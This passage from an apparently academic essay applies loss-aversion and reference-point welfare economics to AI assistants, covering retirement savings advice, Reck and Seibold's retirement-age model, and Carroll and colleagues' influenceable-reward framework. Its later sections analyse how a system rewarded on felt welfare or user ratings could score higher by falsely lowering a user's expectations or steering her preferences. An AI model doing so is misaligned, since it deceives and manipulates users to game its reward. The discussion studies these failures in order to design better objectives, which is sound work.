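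If gains and losses have equal weight, Glasgow's claim also implies that the total bonus from changes over a whole life is the last level minus the first. A person who lives at 5 for decades and rises to 10 on her last day gets the same bonus of 5 as someone who rises from 5 to 10 in her youth and stays there. The second person still has a much better life overall, because she spends far longer at 10. But it is hard to see why the bonus for a rise that lasts one day should be as large as the bonus for one that lasts decades.

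*Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999) questions, in its abstract, some writers' view that it is illogical to value situations by gains and losses. Neither calling such valuations irrational nor pointing to the pain of a loss settles every case. The strongest argument for counting a loss is that the person feels it, and the strongest argument for discounting it is that she has misjudged how much or how long she will feel it. Reck and Seibold show formally how much a policy's welfare effects can depend on whether an economist counts or discounts such losses.

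### Approaches that do not settle whether loss aversion is a mistake

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count one option as better for welfare than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The circumstances can include anything that affects a choice but that an evaluator considers irrelevant to the options' merits, such as their order on a page.

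Suppose a student would sell her mug for more than $7.12 but, if she had no mug, would choose cash over one whenever the amount was more than $3.12. These are the medians from the first mug experiment. In both roles she would choose $8 over the mug and the mug over $3, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the mug between $3 and $8. The rule doesn't rank the mug against $5, because she would keep the mug if she owned it but take the cash if she didn't.

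This avoids having to decide which role reveals her true valuation, but it leaves unresolved many of the cases where an adviser most needs guidance. Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to resolve more of them by discarding choices that rest on a clear mistake, such as misreading the options, though someone then has to show that there was a mistake. Their rule can also preserve an error that affects every choice in the same way.

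The evaluator must also decide what counts as an irrelevant circumstance. If owning the mug only affects how the student sees her options, then her two choices conflict. But if giving up something she owns is part of the outcome, she faces different options when selling and when choosing, so her choices don't conflict. Deciding how to describe the options therefore involves deciding whether losses matter.

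Robert Sugden rejects the search for a consistent preference behind people's choices. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises economists who treat a person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, so that removing the errors would reveal what the agent really wants. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. She may know everything relevant about both and make no mistake in her reasoning. There is then no obvious reason to think that she would have a settled preference between them without the display's influence.

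In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes that economists should care about people's opportunities to get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants change with circumstances. On this view, the person in the running example should be free to accept or decline a one-period rise, and nobody needs to work out whether her loss aversion is a mistake.

The proposal respects her freedom, but it gives little help to an assistant that has to act before it can ask her. The assistant also has to set defaults and order the options, which may influence what she wants. Having more options doesn't always help, either. Kleinberg and colleagues studied loss-averse searchers who could end up worse off, by their own valuation, because of an early offer they were free to refuse.

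In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should not simply aim to satisfy a person's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences change as people learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances. A system that aimed to satisfy a person's current preferences might steer how those preferences develop. A system that combined the person's past, present and future preferences would have to decide how much weight to give each.

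In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They started from four influential papers and the work that cited them, so their sample represents mainstream research better than it represents alternative approaches.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learned rewards can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people will trade one value against another. They propose that a general assistant follow the norms of its role. A good assistant would admit its uncertainty about what a user wants, help her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, respect the values behind her requests without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. It would still use her preferences as evidence about how to help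 her, but would not make satisfying them its goal.

This describes good assistance better than maximising a fixed score does, but somebody must still decide what the norms require when a person's fear of loss conflicts with her long-term interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle the norms collectively. The people who do so will need a view about when a loss is bad for someone, or at least about who gets to judge.

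### Managing the savings of a loss-averse client

An AI assistant might manage the retirement savings of a client who hates to see them fall. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) examine how such a system should handle its user's attitude to risk. They focus mainly on risk aversion, a preference for safer prospects over riskier ones with the same or a higher average payoff. Loss aversion can cause this preference, but a person can also avoid risks without comparing outcomes to a reference point.

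They reproduce an investment company's hypothetical results for three portfolios from 1970 to 2014:

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Growth of $10,000 | Annual return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 8.1% | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 9.4% | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 10.0% | 44.4% |

The client might choose the conservative portfolio and retire with less than half of what the aggressive one would have earned. Stocks may not do as well in the future as they have in the past, and she may have to sell at a loss if she needs the money during a bad year. But if she can leave it invested for decades, avoiding every temporary fall is expensive. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that she may also be risk-averse about her retirement income. If so, deferring to her fear of short-term losses could leave her with the low income she also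 wants to avoid.

How often the client evaluates her savings can reverse her decision, even with the same λ and the same bets. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse once but accept a hundred times. The average gain is $125 per toss, not the $250 the paper gives. With gains counted once and losses 2.25 times, a single toss has a gain–loss value of 500 − 843.75 = −343.75. If she reacts to each of a hundred tosses separately, these values add up to about −$34,400, which far outweighs the average total winnings of $12,500, so she would refuse. If she looks only at the final total, she has about a 7 percent chance of being behind and the gain–loss value is about +$12,100, so she would accept.

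An assistant that learned from her reactions to individual investments would therefore learn to avoid risks that she might accept if she considered her savings as a whole. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a system trained on user ratings could please a risk-averse client with a series of safe choices but leave her with much lower returns.

They distinguish two ways of understanding her caution. It may be instrumental, a strategy for getting what she wants, such as a comfortable retirement. Or it may matter to her intrinsically, because she dislikes living with risk or because caution is part of who she is. They imagine an adviser who secretly takes an extreme risk with a cautious client's savings and ends up making slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost something she values if caution matters to her in itself, but not if it is only a strategy.

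This affects what kind of assistant she should have. Clatterbuck and colleagues call one that acts as her representative a proxy agent, and think it should adopt her attitude to risk as far as possible. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developers can set its attitude to risk or offer a menu, as pension providers do. The views about loss in this section give more specific instructions:

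| View | How the assistant treats a temporary fall in her savings |
|---|---|
| Loss aversion is a mistake | Ignores it, unless it affects what she can eventually spend |
| Felt losses count | Weighs her distress against the higher expected income |
| Glasgow: losses of welfare are bad in themselves | Counts it only if her life goes worse as a result |
| Conservatism about value | Gives the dollars no special protection, but may protect her home |
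| Bernheim and Rangel | Follows choices that stay the same however it presents the options |
| Sugden | Offers her the options and carries out her choice |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Explains the trade-off, finds out what she cares about and respects her decision |

A fall in her account balance does not by itself lower her living standard. If she is still working and never has to sell, her level in the running example stays at 10 while the balance drops and recovers. Glasgow's argument then gives the assistant no reason to avoid the fall unless it makes her life worse in some other way, such as by worrying her. In this case, her loss aversion matters almost entirely because of how the fall feels. Sending her statements less often might spare her distress and help her judge her savings over a longer period, but the assistant should do so only with her agreement, because otherwise it would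 be managing her feelings by keeping her uninformed.

The assistant often won't know how much she minds losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that someone deciding for a person with unknown attitudes should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In Buchak's example, a driver discovers that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but she doesn't need it to stop for repairs and arrive late.

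Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. A client whose assistant was too cautious has lost a chance of a better retirement. Treating that missed chance as less serious than an actual loss already gives losses extra weight, so a developer cannot use the cautious default as a neutral starting point while the importance of losses is in dispute.

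Asking the client helps, but the form of the question matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices between hypothetical gambles poorly predict what they do when the stakes are real. General questions about people's willingness to take risks did better in a German study with about 22,000 participants, where the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. An assistant could learn from such answers roughly how cautious the client is, but not whether she fears a lower income in retirement or seeing her balance fall. To find out, it could show her the same portfolios once as yearly gains and losses and once as retirement incomes. If she chose the conservative portfolio both times, the assistant would have good reason to accept her caution. If her choice changed, it could show her the conflict and let her decide.

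Even if an assistant were sure that her loss aversion was a mistake, it would need a further reason to override her. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that if autonomy matters for its own sake, there is always some reason not to interfere with a person's plans without her consent, whether her caution is a strategy or something she values in itself.

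## What happens to welfare when the reference point is moved

Suppose the person in the running example has a living standard of 10 but had expected 12. Her gain–loss term is −4.5, and her total for the period is 5.5. If someone had led her to expect 8 instead, the term would be +2 and her total would be 12. So if gains and losses count towards welfare, whoever shapes her expectations can make her 6.5 points better off without changing her living standard.

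Governments, employers and advisers routinely shape other people's expectations, and an AI assistant that makes forecasts would too. Reck and Seibold (working paper 2023, published 2026) worked out how moving a reference point affects welfare and applied the result to the German retirement age. Their calculation also helps show what a machine would do if its designers told it to maximise welfare measured this way.

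### A switch between preference and bias

In Reck and Seibold's model, a person buys an amount x of one good and keeps the rest of her income, y, for other things. She chooses as if to maximise

u(x) + y + v(x, r).

The first two terms are her level utility, and v is a gain–loss term that compares x with a reference amount r. An evaluator measures her welfare as

u(x) + y + πv(x, r).

The switch π is 1 if the evaluator regards the gain–loss term as a real preference and 0 if they regard it as a bias. Reck and Seibold calculate welfare both ways and look for conclusions that hold in both, without taking a side.

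Suppose coffee costs $10 a kilo, and a shopper values each further kilo at $20 minus the number of kilos she already buys in a year. Without a gain–loss term, she would buy 10 kilos. Now suppose each kilo short of her reference amount feels like an extra loss of $2, while amounts above it bring no extra pleasure. Reck and Seibold call this simple loss aversion. She would then buy up to 12 kilos to avoid a shortfall. The table gives her welfare in dollars, which is the level utility of the coffee minus its cost, plus the gain–loss term in the last column.

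| Reference amount (kilos) | Kilos she buys | Welfare if the term is a bias | Welfare if it is a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| 14 | 12 | 48 | 44 |

A higher reference amount never helps her. Raising it from 10 to 12 leads her to buy coffee that is worth less to her than it costs. Both ways of measuring welfare agree on this loss, because a shopper who buys her reference amount has neither a gain nor a loss relative to it. From 12 to 14, her purchases stop rising. If the gain-loss term is a bias, this further increase does her no more harm, but if it is a preference, she loses another $4.

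Reck and Seibold separate two effects of a small rise in r. The behavioural effect comes from her buying a different amount. The direct effect is the change in the gain–loss term while her purchases stay the same. Except where she buys exactly the reference amount, welfare changes at the rate

−(1 − π)vₓxᵣ + πvᵣ.

Here vₓ is the change in the gain–loss term from one more unit of the good, xᵣ is the change in her purchases when r rises by one unit, and vᵣ is the change in the gain–loss term from the same rise.

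If π is 1, only the direct effect remains. By the evaluator's standard she already buys the best amount, so buying slightly more or less makes almost no difference (the envelope theorem). If π is 0, only the behavioural effect remains. The comparison doesn't count towards her welfare, but it has led her to buy too much or too little, so her welfare rises if she moves closer to the best amount and falls if she moves farther away.

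The two effects never have opposite signs, though either can be zero, as the behavioural effect is between 12 and 14 kilos. This is because v depends on the difference between x and r, so raising r changes v in the opposite direction to raising x. Under Reck and Seibold's assumptions, a higher r also never leads her to buy less. If the gain–loss term makes her want more coffee, a higher r deepens her loss on one view and worsens her overbuying on the other.

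Prices are different because a higher price costs the shopper money on either view, but also corrects her overbuying if her loss aversion is a bias. Suppose her reference amount is 14 kilos, and the government taxes coffee at $1 a kilo and returns the revenue to her as a lump sum. She cuts her purchases from 12 kilos to 11. If the gain–loss term is a bias, her welfare rises from $48 to $49.50. If it is a preference, her welfare falls from $44 to $43.50, because the tax pushes her farther below an amount she cares about. The best tax is $2 a kilo in the first case, equal to the strength of the bias, and zero in the second.

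### What the result depends on

The two views agree only if the gain–loss term is linear on each side of the reference point, which rules out diminishing sensitivity. Reck and Seibold, in their *Supplemental Appendix for “The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence”*, show what happens without linearity. A shopper far below her reference amount barely notices another kilo, so raising r further can lead her to buy less.

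Suppose sensitivity to the shortfall diminishes as it grows, so that the extra value of reducing it by a kilo is $2 divided by the square root of the shortfall, instead of a constant $2. Raising r from 14 to 26 then cuts her purchases from about 11.2 kilos to 10.5. Her welfare rises by about $0.60 if the term is a bias, because she is closer to the 10 kilos that suit her best, but falls by about $8.50 if it is a preference, because she is much farther below her reference amount. Reck and Seibold leave diminishing sensitivity out of their main analysis because they see little evidence for it in choices without risk. Diminishing sensitivity also makes little difference near the reference point, but it could matter a great deal to a policy or a machine that moves r a long way.

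Adding a second reference point can also change the result. Suppose the shopper has a reference amount for money as well, and buying her reference amount of coffee leaves her with exactly that much money. Buying more coffee then counts as a loss of money, and buying less counts as a loss of coffee. The effect still has the same direction under both views, but lowering r is no longer always an improvement. The best reference amount is 10 kilos, which is what she would buy without any gain–loss term.

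If the two reference amounts don't fit her budget, the views can lead to different conclusions. Fear of overspending may keep her below 10 kilos of coffee. Raising her reference amount for coffee then adds a fear of having too little. If both fears are biases, the second offsets the first, but if both are real preferences, the higher reference amount only adds to her losses.

Even with one good and no diminishing sensitivity, the effect depends on the form of the gain–loss term, which her choices may not reveal. Suppose she has no extra dislike of a shortfall but values coffee above her reference amount less. She could buy the same amounts as a loss-averse shopper at every price, yet a higher reference amount would make her better off. Reck and Seibold consider this case unlikely because of psychological and neurological evidence that losses hurt.

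The running example has a similar problem. When r is outside the person's control, her choices are the same as if her level utility were 2x, losses had a weight of 1.25 and gains had none. The two versions differ only by r, which she cannot change, but they assign different benefits to lowering her expectations. If x stays at 10, moving r from 10 to 8 adds 2 points in the running example and nothing in the other version. In the running example, the less she expects, the better off she is, without limit. Her choices among the offers of different lengths discussed earlier could distinguish the two versions, but only because accepting an offer changed her later reference point.

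### The German retirement age

Reck and Seibold applied their model to administrative records of German workers born in 1946. The pension system presented 65 as the normal retirement age. Workers were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they turned 65 as the pattern at neighbouring ages would predict. Financial incentives discouraged retiring at exactly 65, because for most workers each year of delay raised the pension by 3.6 percent before that age and by 6 percent afterwards.

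Reck and Seibold infer that workers treat the normal retirement age as a reference point for leisure. They estimate that working beyond it feels like a loss worth about 46 percent of gross pay, on top of the ordinary burden of work. Some of the clustering of retirements at that age could have other causes, such as contracts or customs that end employment at 65. Raising the normal age would then reduce workers' sense of loss by less than the model implies.

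Raising the normal retirement age lowers the reference point, because workers come to expect fewer years of leisure. Reck and Seibold simulated an increase from 65 to 66. They compared it with raising the pension bonus for working past 65 from 6 to 10.4 percent a year, which delays retirement by the same 4.5 months on average. The table gives the average effects per worker in euros.

| Effect | Age 66, no benefit cut | Age 66, with benefit cut | Larger bonus |
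|---|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | +10,017 | −1,741 |
| Worker's consumption | +4,230 | +571 | +12,147 |
| Burden of working longer | −2,950 | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| Extra sense of loss from working longer | −6,835 | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Relief from the lower reference point | +7,946 | +7,946 | 0 |
| Total welfare if loss aversion is a bias | +7,638 | +7,638 | +8,219 |
| Total welfare if it is a preference | +8,749 | +8,749 | −523 |

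Raising the age increases total welfare whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference, but the larger bonus helps only if it is a bias. In further simulations, the best bonus was 20.4 percent a year if loss aversion is a bias and 7.8 percent if it is a preference.

Although the total is higher, the pension system gains at workers' expense when a later normal retirement age comes with a benefit cut, as it usually does in practice. The average worker then loses €2,379 if loss aversion is a bias and €1,268 if it is a preference, while the pension system gains about €10,000. If loss aversion is a preference, about nine-tenths of the total gain is relief from the lower reference point, which workers feel only because their idea of when people normally retire has changed.

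Reck and Seibold advise against raising the normal retirement age as far as possible, even though simple loss aversion, taken at face value, implies that the government should. Workers may not believe that 80 is a normal age to retire, and if they don't, it would not become their reference point. The benefit cuts also make large increases unpopular. Workers may also have a reference point for lifetime consumption. Those who retire before the normal age would then feel poorer than they should be, and raising that age would make this worse.

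To allow for this, Reck and Seibold estimated that about 13 percent of the workers clustered at 65 had delayed retirement. Fear of losing income makes people retire later than they otherwise would, while fear of losing leisure makes them retire earlier. With the 13 percent estimate, raising the retirement age to 66 still increases total welfare, by about €7,600 per worker if loss aversion is a bias and €2,700 if it is a preference. The best age is above 68 in the first case and slightly below 66 in the second.

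The 13 percent figure relies on a strong assumption about when people would retire without a reference point. If the true share were between about 18 and 40 percent, the reform would raise total welfare when loss aversion is a bias and lower it when loss aversion is a preference. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns one person at a time, because the reform helps some workers and harms others, and the size of each effect depends on π. In the published version, Reck and Seibold claim positive effects only for local increases, meaning small ones near the present age.

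The analysis also assumes that policy can move a reference point. In a 2025 presentation, Reck and Seibold cite growing evidence that it can in some settings, at least locally. For example, when Germany changed its statutory retirement ages, the clusters of retirements at those ages moved too.

### Raising the score by lowering expectations

An AI system could move reference points more precisely than a pension ministry, because it can make a separate forecast for each person. Suppose an assistant manages the finances of the person in the running example, and its reward is her total for each period, including the gain–loss term. It could raise her living standard from 10 to 12 and tell her to expect this, or leave her at 10 and lead her to expect 8. Either way, her total is 12. If raising her living standard is at all costly or uncertain, the assistant does better by lowering her expectations.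 It could also let her reference point fall by waiting for her to get used to less.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people predict outcomes correctly, which rules out such manipulation. Reck and Seibold note that one motive for this assumption was that people would otherwise prefer to expect little. The assumption is reasonable for someone making a familiar decision, but less so for someone who depends on a system that has more information than she does. If every forecast is two points too low, she may eventually notice and correct for it, but the system will have received its reward by then.

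Designers cannot always avoid the problem by leaving gains and losses out of the reward. This works in the running example, because her living standard is 10 whatever she expects. But the coffee shopper with a reference amount of 12 buys too much, and a system that treated her loss aversion as a bias could raise her welfare from $48 to $50 by lowering her reference amount to 10. With simple loss aversion, a system that can influence what people buy may therefore increase its reward by lowering their expectations, whether its designers count gains and losses as part of welfare or treat loss aversion as a bias.

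A welfare measure could also count the effect of the bad news. If she expects 10 and the assistant tells her to expect 8, she might feel a loss of 4.5 when she hears it and a gain of 2 when her living standard turns out to be 10. The false warning would then lower her welfare by 2.5 points overall. This protects people who already have an expectation, but not a new user whose first expectation comes from the system.

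### Reward functions that change while the system acts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a general framework for these problems. The standard model of planning over time, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. The paper's Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has one for each cognitive state θ (theta) the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

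In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who dislikes them at first but comes to want more after seeing them. The original Bob would want the system never to show them, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, but once converted he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

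If a designer adds θ to the state, as they can with r, the system can predict how Bob will evaluate its actions, but the designer still has to decide which of his evaluations the system should try to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive to influence someone if every plan that is best by its own objective makes her reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. They prove that this incentive can arise when the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each moment by how the person evaluates it at the time.

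The theorem covers cases with two possible reward functions, no element of chance and a change from one function to the other that the system can cause but not undo. Suppose the system can achieve a higher long-run average reward after the change, judged by the new function, than without it, judged by the old one. If the system plans far enough ahead, every best plan then includes the change, because the reward it gives up to cause the change is limited while the gain keeps accumulating. The same logic applies to Bob, although his change is reversible. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step.

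Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It can make influence impossible or not worthwhile, but it can also leave out the harm that influence does later. A system that recommends articles may choose clickbait if it plans only for the next click, but avoid it if its plan also accounts for the reader's later loss of trust.

### Eight objectives and a movable expectation

The reference point can take the place of θ in this framework, although Carroll and colleagues did not study this case. Suppose a system plans for two periods for a person whose living standard is 10 and who expects 10. In each period, it can give her an honest forecast or falsely predict 8. A false forecast leads her to make worse decisions, which reduces her living standard to 9.5 in that period, and it lowers her reference point to 8 in the next.

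If the system misleads her only in the first period, her totals are 8.375 and 12, for a sum of 20.375. Honesty gives her 10 in each period, or 20, so real-time reward favours the false forecast. The false forecast scores higher only because the system changes the standard of comparison between the two periods. Judged from a fixed reference point of either 8 or 10, honesty is better because her living standard is higher. Since both reference points favour the same plan, the case is not normatively ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues note that real-time reward can lead to the wrong plan even in unambiguous cases.

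People can also expect too much. Suppose an advertisement has led her to expect 12 in both periods, although her living standard will be 10. The system can say nothing, or tell her the truth in the first period so that she expects 10 in the second. For both cases, the table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Falsely predict 8? | Correct the false hope of 12? |
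|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each period | Yes | Yes |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to every period | Yes, in the last period | Yes |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | No | Indifferent |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had without the system | No | Indifferent |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each period, but the system may not alter it | No | Not allowed |
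| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring later periods | No | Indifferent |
| Privileged reward | One chosen by the designer | No | Indifferent |
| ParetoUD | All those she could have, none of which may rate the plan below doing nothing | No | Indifferent |

Only real-time and final reward favour correcting her false hope to spare her disappointment, and they are also the two objectives that favour misleading her. Most of the others would favour telling her the truth only if it improved her decisions. Under constrained real-time reward, the system would have to leave her misinformed, because the truth would change what she expects. A myopic system would avoid the false forecast here only because the benefit comes a period later. If the forecast lowered her reference point at once, a myopic system would mislead her too.

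Objectives that work well in this application fail in other cases. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximised his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from a user who approves of his own unhealthy thinking. The chatbot might keep encouraging that thinking when he would otherwise have come to question it.

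The more cautious objectives may leave a system with nothing useful to do. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal plan under constrained real-time reward. The same can happen with ParetoUD, which they designed to allow influence that is acceptable under every possible evaluation. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are. The examples also assume that the system already knows how a person's evaluations will change, which it would have to learn in practice.

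Carroll and colleagues compare these objectives with existing training methods, though they acknowledge that the comparisons are simplified. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward. Training a chatbot on ratings collected after each answer resembles final reward, because the rater judges the answer after the chatbot could have influenced her. If her rating depends on what she expected, a chatbot might earn a better one by first warning her that the question is almost impossible. The experiment suggested in the section on ratings, in which people see either good or poor answers before they all rate the same answer, would help show whether such warnings could work.

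The numbers alone don't show whether it is wrong to lower someone's expectations. A surgeon who explains the real risks of an operation and a broker who talks down a fund he expects to do well could both lower a person's reference point from 10 to 8. Carroll and colleagues find that people may judge the same mathematical example differently when it comes with a different story. They suggest that a future framework could let people evaluate changes in their own reward functions. The person in the running example could then object to how a system had changed her expectations, even if she was pleased with the outcome.

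Expectations, unlike tastes, can be accurate or inaccurate, so they also allow a simpler safeguard. If the system may give only forecasts that match its own predictions, real-time reward leads it to tell her to expect 10 in both cases in the table. But it could still move her reference point in other ways. Without telling her anything false, it could make her living standard of 10 feel like a gain by encouraging her to set a goal of 8 or drawing her attention to neighbours who live at 7.

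## Comparing future states after people have adapted

### Two states that each look better from inside

Suppose the person in the running example cares about two goods, income and free time. She values each as she valued her living standard, and losses still count 2.25 times as much as equal gains. In state A she has 12 units of income and 8 of free time. In state B she has 9 of income and 12 of free time. She is fully used to one state and can move permanently to the other.

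If she lives in A, she receives 20 per period. Moving to B adds 1 in level utility and 4 for the gain in free time, but the loss of 3 units of income subtracts 6.75. In the first period, the move scores 1 + 4 − 6.75 = −1.75 compared with staying. If she lives in B, moving to A subtracts 1 in level utility, adds 3 for income and subtracts 9 for free time, for a total of −7. If she considers only the first period, she prefers the state she is already in. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, the two refusals together would count as a sign of status quo bias, although each reflects a loss she would feel.

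If she adapts after one period, B gives her 21 in each later period, against 20 in A. Her running total compared with staying in A is −1.75 after one period, −0.75 after two and +0.25 after three, so she has gained overall from the third period on. Moving from B to A always leaves her worse off, because she starts with −7 and loses another point in every later period. Even an impatient person should accept B, as long as she weights each period at more than about 0.64 times the one before.

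### Choosing a welfare baseline

An evaluator who wants a single score for each state needs a welfare baseline, the reference point for measuring gains and losses. The table gives the scores of A and B for one period under several baselines.

| Welfare baseline | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 20 | 18.25 |
| State B | 14 | 21 |
| A fixed neutral level of 10 for each good | 17.5 | 20.75 |
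| None (levels only) | 20 | 21 |

Using her current state as the baseline respects her present view, but it makes the answer depend on history. If a coin toss puts one of two twins with identical tastes in A and the other in B, the evaluator would have to judge A better for the first twin and B better for the second. If the evaluator applies the same baseline to all future periods, the income the first twin would lose in moving to B counts against B for the rest of her life, although she would feel the loss for only one period.

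The evaluator could instead use the state she would move to as the baseline, on the grounds that she will adapt to it. With this baseline, moving from A to B counts as an improvement, by 21 to 14, and so does moving from B back to A, by 20 to 18.25. A planner that followed it would move her back and forth forever. She would receive 18.25 and 14 in alternate periods, an average of about 16.1, which is worse than staying in either state.

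A fixed neutral level avoids this circle, but somebody has to choose the level, and the choice can change the ranking. With a neutral level of 12 for income and 10 for free time, B is ahead by 0.75. Lowering the neutral level of free time to 9 puts A ahead by 0.5. A fixed level also counts losses that nobody feels. In the original version of the example, with one good and a neutral level of 10, someone who has lived at 6 all her life has no sense of loss, but she would score 6 − 9 = −3 in every period, the same as in the worst period after a fall from 10.

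With no baseline, the evaluator compares levels and always ranks B above A. This ranking is consistent, but it ignores how the person experiences moving between the two states. Alternating between A and B gives an average level of 20.5, so the evaluator would rank it above staying in A. The person's own average, which includes her experience of the moves, would be about 16.1.

The most defensible method counts levels in every period and adds gains and losses only while the person feels them, measured from her actual reference point at the time. This is why the move to B became worthwhile in the third period. It is also why the twins should receive different advice about a short stay in B but the same advice about a permanent one. People born into B never make the transition, so only the levels matter for them. The method shares a weakness with the objectives in the previous section, because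 anyone who can shift a person's expectations can also shift her score.

### How long a change goes on counting

Real people may take much longer than one period to adapt. Suppose her living standard rises permanently by an amount Δ, and her reference point closes a share a of the remaining gap each period. In the first period the reference point is still at the old level, so her gain is Δ. In the second period the gap has shrunk to Δ(1 − a), in the third to Δ(1 − a)², and so on. Her gains add up to

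Δ + Δ(1 − a) + Δ(1 − a)² + … = Δ/a.

When a = 0.25, a rise from 10 to 12 brings gains of 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, which add up to 2/0.25 = 8. Her only other benefit is the higher level itself, which is worth 2 more in every period. A permanent fall of the same size brings losses totalling 2.25 × 8 = 18, and a level that is lower by 2.

Slow adaptation therefore makes a change in circumstances matter more, but only by a finite amount, while the effect of a difference in levels accumulates in every period. For the move from A to B, the gains and losses sum to −2.75/a, which is −11 when a is 0.25. From the fifth period after the move, she is better off than she would have been in A, and by the eleventh she has made up for the periods when she was worse off.

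If she adapts to the two goods at different speeds, the wait can be much longer. Suppose she is used to the extra free time after one period, but each period closes only a quarter of the remaining gap between the income she is used to and her new income. Her gain is worth 4 in total and her loss 27, so she needs 23 periods to make up the difference. If she never got used to the lower income, B would be worse for her by 5.75 in every period after the first. Whether she should move therefore depends on how fast and how fully people adapt to each kind of change, which is an empirical question.

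### How far people adapt

In the running example, adaptation removes only the gain–loss term. Psychologists usually mean something broader by the term "adaptation". *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) defines it as a weakening of the feelings that good and bad circumstances produce. If this weakening were complete, someone whose living standard fell from 10 to 6 would eventually feel as good as before, so her feelings would give no reason to prefer either level.

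Lotteries offer a good test because chance decides who becomes richer. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. The 3,362 respondents, 69 percent of those invited, had won $277 million in total. The researchers compared players only within groups in which chance alone determined the size of the prize. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, and the survey invitation did not mention lotteries.

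Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It raised satisfaction with personal finances by 0.067 standard deviations. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 provides about $6,000 a year. The effect on life satisfaction was similar to the difference between households whose incomes differ by that much, so it is less trivial than it looks. For happiness and mental health, the effect was only about a third of the corresponding difference.

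The effect on life satisfaction did not appear to fade. It was 0.058 standard deviations among players who had won at least 11 years earlier. Only satisfaction with finances declined with time. Lindqvist and colleagues warn that people who won in different years may differ in other ways, but they have little doubt that adaptation was still incomplete well over a decade after a win.

The survey began five years after the most recent draws, so it would have missed any early joy that had worn off. Both findings fit the running example, in which the gain disappears and the higher level remains. The winners also still had much of the money, which earlier studies of the same players found they spent slowly. This suggests that the lasting effect comes from a lasting difference in wealth rather than from the memory of winning.

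Evidence on illness seems to point the other way. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (2008), Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people carried handheld computers for a week and recorded their mood when the devices beeped at random times. The two groups' moods differed only slightly, although healthy people expect life on dialysis to be much worse than their own.

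Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can show how patients felt before they fell ill, which comparisons of patients with other people cannot. They have found less recovery than those comparisons. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. People who lost their jobs became less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level even after finding work. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) found lasting falls in satisfaction and little adaptation among people in German and British panels who became disabled.

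These results do not support a single rate of adaptation that an evaluator could apply to every change. The dialysis study recorded momentary mood, while participants in the panels judged their lives as a whole, and these two kinds of measure produced different results among the lottery winners.

### Adapting or rescaling the answers

People might also report the same happiness as before without feeling the same. Suppose someone rates her life at 7 out of 10 when her living standard is 10, and gives the same rating a few years after her living standard falls to 6. She may feel as well as she used to. But she may also have begun to use 7 for a life she would once have rated at 5, because she now compares herself with other people in her position or with her worst days after the fall. An evaluator who assumed that the same rating meant the same happiness would then miss a decline in how she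 feels.

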